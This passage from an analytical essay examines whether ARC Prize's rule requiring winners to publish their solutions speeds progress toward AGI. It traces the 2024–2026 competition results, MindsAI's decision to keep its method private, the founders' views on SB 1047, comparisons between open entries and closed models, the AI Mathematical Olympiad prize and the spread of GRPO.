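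But Greenblatt's method used far more computing power than a single prompt. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a similar approach could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle. That would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. A developer with enough money can apparently use computing power to make up for some missing ideas.

To support the second premise, Knoop traces the history of the transformer. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published a method for turning one sequence of words into another. Dzmitry Bahdanau, at Jacobs University in Germany, built on it with attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Google researchers made attention the basis of the transformer in 2017, and Alec Radford and Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, used the transformer to build the GPT models. Bahdanau's work is the best evidence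 for openness, because he was extending the research of a company he didn't work for. Sutskever's work at OpenAI is weaker evidence, since he could have taken much of his knowledge with him from Google.

Knoop expected the next such idea to come from an outsider too. About 300 teams had entered the 2023 competition, and he told Sequoia Capital that nearly all of them were individuals or outsiders to AI research, with backgrounds in fields such as physics, mechanical engineering and video games. He thinks a prize works best when one person or a small team can make the breakthrough and others can quickly check it and build on it. By his rough count, language-model start-ups received $20 billion in 2023, while companies trying new approaches to AGI received a couple of hundred million. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) quoted him as saying "We are idea-constrained for AGI".

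The GPT-4 report shows that the third premise is largely true. Knoop complained that Google had disclosed just as little about how Gemini handled very long inputs.

Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", for two reasons. It had led the other labs to stop publishing, and it had set off so much excitement about language models, which he thinks lead away from AGI, that they "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Checking his estimate would require a comparison with a world in which the labs had kept publishing, which nobody can observe.

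Chollet offered no measurement to support his estimate of a ten-year setback, and the dates make it hard to take literally. He said everything had been openly shared four years earlier. Even if progress had stopped completely then, the field would have lost only four years by the time he spoke, so most of the ten years must be a forecast.

The two causes also call for different remedies, because publishing would fix the first but could make the second worse. If OpenAI had described GPT-4 as fully as it described GPT-3, which Meta went on to imitate, more companies would probably have built similar models, leaving even fewer researchers to explore the alternatives Chollet prefers.

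Six months after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) announced that AGI progress was "no longer stalled". It partly credited the competition, but its main examples were AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, and OpenAI's o1, which it called the biggest leap in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2. Both came from companies that Knoop had criticised for secrecy. Chollet had told Patel that there is no progress without sharing, which was already false if taken literally. The weaker claim that more sharing would have produced more progress could still be true.

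### Whether delay is a loss

If Chollet's estimate is right, people who want more time for safety research would count OpenAI's secrecy as one of the most useful things it has done. A delay of five to ten years is several times the extra year or two that Dario Amodei later wanted for alignment work. The founders' argument shows at most that openness brings AGI sooner. Whether that is desirable depends on how dangerous AGI would be and how well people would use the extra time.

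The founders also hoped for the kind of breakthrough that worried Bostrom, in which a small group finds the last missing insight. Knoop guessed that the winning ARC-AGI solution would be a seven-billion-parameter model and 10,000 lines of code, a system one person could run at home. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for Cognitive Revolution, worried that such a small system would have no room for the understanding of human values that large language models pick up from text. Chollet thought a solution would be a huge milestone towards AGI, but did not expect it to be AGI itself.

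Knoop dismissed the larger fear, telling Sequoia Capital that people had reasoned their way to a "mythical story of a very bad outcome" without empirical evidence. He expects AGI to arrive in a series of small steps, which would let regulators see what each system can do before deciding what to allow. He thinks a pause would cut off good futures far too early and might prevent useful AGI from ever arriving.

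Chollet said less about risk in his statements for the prize. In a January 2025 foreword (ARC Prize, 2025), both founders wrote that they aimed to "inspire progress", not to measure AI risk, as they thought most frontier benchmarks did.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for precaution instead. He fears that humanity could "sleepwalk – even race – into a fog" with a catastrophe behind it. On this view, the lack of evidence about systems nobody has built yet is a reason for care.

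Knoop's wait-and-see approach also fits badly with his prize's publication rule. Waiting for evidence makes most sense when a mistake can be reversed, and a regulator cannot recall a method once it is public.

The disagreement became practical in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from another model, and that passed thresholds for computing power. It would have required developers to guard against misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications", and to take reasonable care not to cause or enable critical harms. Knoop was the fifth of 228 people to sign an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, on the grounds that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small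 businesses.

Few if any ARC Prize contestants were spending anything like $10 million, so the bill would hardly have affected them directly. Siddhartha Jain, an Nvidia researcher who also signed, objected more convincingly that open-source developers rely on models that big organisations have already trained, and that those organisations might stop releasing weights if they were responsible for what other people did with them. Such a change would soon affect contestants in an offline competition. Bengio (2024), who supported the bill, told critics that he had favoured open source all his life but did not think it was good in all circumstances.

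Newsom vetoed the bill. Knoop evidently wrote ARC Prize's announcement of the 2024 results, since it thanks the other three organisers by name. He says there that the bill was rooted in the belief that scaling would produce AGI, and that Newsom "(correctly, in my view)" saw that innovation was still needed. But if Knoop is right that a small, cheap program might make the breakthrough, a law based on training costs would miss it, which is as much a reason to write a different law as to have none.

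### MindsAI keeps its method

By the time the first competition closed in November 2024, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize, by then worth $600,000. MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, had the highest score, 55.5%, and had also held the record of 33% at the end of 2023. It chose not to publish its solution, which made it ineligible to win. The first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5% and released their code. The next two entrants scored 40% each.

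Chollet and colleagues do not give MindsAI's reasons for not publishing, but a team might have a financial reason to make the same choice. By publishing, MindsAI would have won $25,000, and at most another $50,000 if it had also won the best paper award. Knoop had seen founders joke online that they would pay $10 million to anyone who brought them a solution instead of sharing it. Even a 1% chance of such an offer would be worth $100,000 on average, more than both prizes together. The $600,000 grand prize would have been harder to turn down, because a team would need a 6% chance of the $10 million to match it.

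The 2024 rules also let a team see its score on the hidden puzzles before deciding whether to publish, because the organisers checked eligibility only after the competition had ended. The score is valuable even without the prize, since a team can use it to show investors or employers that its method works on puzzles its designers have never seen. MindsAI even received the publicity, because the organisers summed up the year's progress as a rise from 33% to 55.5%, which was MindsAI's score.

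Knoop had already considered this problem in the summer, when Labenz asked him what would happen if a winner used a high score to raise money. He replied that knowing something is possible motivates others to achieve it, and compared this to the four-minute mile. The competition would also continue until somebody published a solution.

He was largely right. MindsAI had pioneered test-time training for ARC-AGI, in which a program briefly retrains its language model on each new puzzle's example pairs before answering. Chollet had described the technique to Patel on launch day and said that such models scored only 1% or 2% without it. Chollet and colleagues report that MindsAI's results inspired many teams, including the ARChitects, to invent their own versions. The public therefore ended the year with a method that scored about two percentage points below the secret one.

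The same facts count against the claim that sharing drives progress. The record rose by 22.5 points in 2024, and MindsAI, the team that set it, never published its method. The publication rule could not have caused much of the rise either, because the winners released their code only after the competition had closed. The larger prizes and the publicity are more likely explanations. MindsAI's rivals did benefit from partial openness, since they knew roughly what the team was doing and how well it worked. But they had to spend time working out the details themselves, and they had no access to anything that only MindsAI had discovered.

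Knoop admitted that the prize system was "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups, citing MindsAI as evidence. The announcement says the biggest surprise of 2024 was how many such start-ups had changed their plans to work on ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues also conceded that the smaller prizes would not persuade investor-backed companies or large corporate labs to share, and promised to redesign the next competition.

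### Publishing before the score

In 2025 the organisers began requiring teams to publish their solutions before receiving their final scores. Contestants could see their scores on one set of hidden puzzles throughout the competition, but the prizes depended on a second set, which Kaggle scored once at the end. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder series of puzzles, each set contained 120.

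Under this rule, MindsAI could not have obtained an official score of 55.5% and then kept its method secret. But a team could still see its score during the competition and, if it was high, leave without publishing. Investors might find that score almost as convincing as an official one. The organisers raised the grand prize to $700,000, to be shared by up to five teams, but left the prize for the top score at $25,000, so publishing did not become much more rewarding.

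MindsAI, which had kept its method private in 2024, came third in 2025 with 12.64% on the harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that all the winning solutions were open source, so MindsAI published its 2025 method, for a prize of $5,000. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and MindsAI had less to protect than in 2024, when it had the best method in the competition. Its 2025 score was about half the winner's 24.03%.

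Knoop planned to go further than the licence rule. He told Patel that the organisers would spend December to February spreading the knowledge behind the top scores, so that everyone could start the next competition from the best known methods. He expected to repeat this every year until somebody reached 85%. The 2025 winners, a team called NVARC, built on the ARChitects' published entry, which they could not have done with MindsAI's unpublished one.

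### The founders' own company

Chollet and Knoop also run a company, Ndea, that is trying to build AGI. *Ndea*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes a team of 15 that wants to merge deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit examples. Chollet had recommended this combination in the Patel interview, so the general idea is public. The profile contains no policy on publishing research. It describes Ndea's larger goal as a factory for "inventing and commercializing N ideas".

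A company that plans to sell its ideas has the same reason for secrecy as the start-ups that Knoop found hard to attract. The founders are not breaking their own rule, because it applies only to people who compete for the prizes and ARC Prize is a separate non-profit. But Ndea, like any other company, can use every winning entry free of charge, and the rules don't require it to publish in return.

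## What the open competitions produced, 2024 to 2026

A publication rule speeds up research only if other people use what the winners publish. The clearest case is NVARC, the team of two Nvidia employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, that won ARC Prize in 2025. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that when the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came out early that year, the methods from the 2024 contest scored in the low single digits on them. NVARC started from the ARChitects' published entry, kept its test-time training and reached 24.03%.

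NVARC's main addition was new training puzzles. Nvidia explains that the slow, step-by-step reasoning of large language models would not fit within the contest's time limit, so the team did that work beforehand. It used large open-weight models to invent the puzzles, then trained a model with four billion parameters to solve them quickly. The ARChitects came second in 2025, scoring 16.53% with their own new design. They lost to NVARC, which had improved their old entry, and this is a good argument for publication. It is harder to say how much of NVARC's score came from the borrowed code, because Nvidia could also supply expertise and computing power that most contestants lack.

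NVARC also used parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters that scores 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published the model in October 2025, weeks before the contest closed, and the paper describing it later won the $50,000 first prize for papers (ARC Prize, 2025). Nothing required Jolicoeur-Martineau to publish before the deadline, so NVARC benefited here from ordinary open research rather than the ARC Prize rule.

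In 2026 two other contestants built on NVARC. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the short program that best accounts for a puzzle's examples. AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and takes about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. It finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest hardware, which left time to run NVARC's program as well. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, about seven points above NVARC's winning score, though the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles.

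### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced its third-year results on 4 December 2026. According to the news site Paktechstan, four teams scored above 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. All the winning solutions are open source. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

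The organisers had greatly increased the rewards for publishing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $75,000 for the top score, three times the 2025 amount, and $275,000 for the best written explanation of a solution. It also lists $150,000 for the first eligible solution above 85%, a prize the four teams shared. Chen received about $450,000 in all, whereas MindsAI had given up at most $75,000 by keeping its method private in 2024.

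The 2026 competition had a second track, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gives the scoring formula. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15. Each level is weighted by its number, so level two counts twice as much as level one. In a game with three levels, an AI that finishes the first two at human pace and fails the third scores 3/6, or 50%. If it takes twice as many actions on those two levels, it scores 12.5%.

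Tufa Labs won this track with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### Why the scores rose

The ARC-AGI-2 record rose by 67 points in a year. Contestants had four Nvidia L4 processors for 12 hours in both 2025 and 2026, so the rise did not come from more hardware. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose without more hardware. Tufa Labs won a prize for the best entry by the end of June with a program that, according to Banwait, scored just 1.21% on the hidden games. That program had the same single processor and nine-hour limit as the final entries.

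The two tracks attracted 8,466 teams in 2026, compared with 1,455 for the single track in 2025, and the number of papers rose from 90 to 708. Having more teams makes a very good entry more likely, regardless of the rules on sharing.

Better open-weight models probably mattered most. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle. Each writes and tests a program that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the game's rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, so it can still consult them when the game has become too long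 for the model to take in at once.

Much of the work went into fitting the model into memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its 176 billion parameters take up about 352 gigabytes, while the contest processors have 96 gigabytes of memory. Frieder removed some of the specialised sub-networks that make up the model and stored the rest of them at three bits per parameter. Frieder then trained the smaller model to imitate the original, and also trained it by reinforcement learning on records of earlier attempts. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which contestants can see before the final scoring.

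Frieder concludes that no single component produced these scores, but entries without a large model scored much lower. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% for a system with 48 million parameters under the contest's limits. The comparison is rough, because the teams with small models may also have been less experienced or spent less time, but it suggests that methods alone, without a large model, would have produced a record score of about a third.

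Frieder's system also draws little on the line of entries from the ARChitects to NVARC. Those entries retrained a small model on each puzzle, whereas Frieder's system writes programs and runs on Codex, OpenAI's open-source software for coding agents. This entry therefore seems to have depended less on the publication rule than on Alibaba's release of a model and OpenAI's release of Codex.

ARC-AGI-3 offers a more direct test of the rule, because the organisers paid teams to publish halfway through the contest. ARC Prize released the three best entries from June and advised newcomers to copy one of them or an official template. The teams in second and third place had built on such a template, which originally ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The published entries gave everyone a starting point, though a weak one. Banwait puts the second-placed entry's score at 0.87%. Tufa Labs won both in June and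 in the final, although its rivals had four months to read its June code.

Tufa Labs credited its early gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the game. It found that hand-made tools hindered the model. Banwait disagrees, and built a program that describes each game screen to the model, including which objects might be the player or the goal. Banwait's entry scored 16.53% on the hidden games, more than 13 times Tufa's June score. But Banwait also used a newer model than Tufa used in June, so the score doesn't show which of them is right.

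Banwait's first attempt shows that shared code can do little without a strong model. Banwait adapted Prime Agent, an open program that scored 95.5% on the public games when it ran on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5. The adapted version ran on an open model under the contest's limits and scored between 0 and 0.27% on the hidden games.

### How the closed models compare

By the end of 2026 the best closed models still led on both tests.

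| Test | Best contest entry | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, end of 2025 | 24.03% (NVARC) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5); 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with added software) |
| ARC-AGI-2, end of 2026 | 91.25% (Fields Model) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, end of 2026 | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's preferred setup) |

A closed model had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by 9 June 2026, the date on which ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on 9 July, almost four months before the contest closed on 2 November. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had already called the older puzzles "effectively saturated", largely because of software people had built around the models.

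However, the contestants and the companies did not take the same test. Contest entries run offline on a private set of puzzles, while closed models run on the companies' computers and are tested on a semi-private set. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. Closed models may also have an advantage from training on the public puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it correctly called the number 3 green, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours. Open models may well have learned from the same public puzzles, so the companies' advantage from this may be smaller than it first appears.

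The budgets differ even more. Contest entries get $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. In 2025, NVARC spent 20 cents per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 and the best system built on Gemini 3 Pro cost about $30. For ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs had one processor for nine hours. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of that model's best run at $26,000 in one test setup and $19,000 in another.

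The setup matters most on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a "provider adapter", the company's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had earlier argued that a benchmark never measures a model apart from the technology around it, while ARC Prize wanted the same setup for every company.

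Tufa's free program scored 72.56%, and OpenAI's best model scored 70.3%. But the 100% score is the fairer comparison, because Tufa Labs could design its own software for these games and let the model keep whatever it needed. The open entries came fairly close to that score at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The companies also benefit from what others publish. In 2025 Poetiq released software that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and ARC Prize expected the closed companies to build similar improvements into their products. Nvidia (2026) reports that its AVO software raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, though Banwait notes that the 100% came from the public games and had not been independently certified. Puget, who won the open contest in 2025, is a co-author, so his experience could help improve a closed model, while contestants cannot look inside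 Claude to improve their own models.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets set up a similar competition for mathematics in November 2023. Half of its $10 million is for a publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rest pays for smaller progress prizes, whose winners must publish their models and code. As in ARC Prize, contestants upload programs to Kaggle, where they run offline on hidden problems.

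Numina, a non-profit, won the first round in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems. It had adapted a model from the DeepSeekMath family, which DeepSeek had released that February. A team from Nvidia that included Sorokin won the second round in 2025, solving 34 of 50 harder problems. The team trained one of Alibaba's open-weight models on solutions generated by other open models, including DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's o3 solved 47 of 50 problems from the same competition, but it used far more computing power and was tested on a different set of problems from the 50 that decided the prize.

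In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems with unreleased models. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported a gold-medal score on the same problems. The prize had helped produce good small models and public training data, but a company outside the contest produced an open model of the standard XTX wanted.

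### How fast a published method spreads

DeepSeek's work also shows what can happen when a company publishes a training method voluntarily. Its paper on DeepSeekMath in February 2024 introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives each one a reward *r*. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

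*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The usual method at the time needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

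Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models by September 2024. Most of the field took notice only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which it had trained with the method. Hugging Face added GRPO to its free training library the same month. Because DeepSeek had published the details of the method, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore were able to discover that the original formula encouraged models to make their wrong answers longer, and they published a correction by March.

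This is stronger evidence that openness speeds up research than anything in the prize competitions, and it supports the argument Yann LeCun made when R1 came out. It also shows how quickly rivals can catch up. OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months and published how it had done so.

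### A test on research mathematics

Contest scores may overstate how close open models are to closed ones in general. Contestants can spend months preparing a system for one kind of puzzle, and the puzzles require no specialist knowledge. In October, First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, compared five systems on ten problems from fields such as geometry and statistics. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

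ProofCouncil, a program built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. The only entrant with an open-weight model used Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, and made major errors in every answer it submitted. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind. First Proof contrasts this with the roughly four-month lag that the research group Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks in May. Four months is also about the interval between o1 and R1, between the closed and open gold-medal scores, and between GPT-5.6 and Chen's entry on ARC-AGI-2.

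One entrant and ten problems are too few to establish how far behind open models are. The software around Kimi K3 may have suited it badly, and Moonshot released an improved version later that month. First Proof nevertheless found the gap so large that it plans to test open and closed systems separately in January 2027.

### Harm from published solutions

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a published prize solution to cause harm. This is unsurprising for the early ARC-AGI entries, since a program that fills in coloured grids has little criminal use. Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom feared that publication would help careless developers go faster, and the lack of documented cases does not address that concern, because such help would not produce an incident to document.

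The newer entries have more general uses. Frieder's way of fitting a 176-billion-parameter model into 96 gigabytes could help both a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers and a hacker who wants a capable model that no company can switch off. The added danger is probably small, because researchers had published methods for shrinking models long before the contest.
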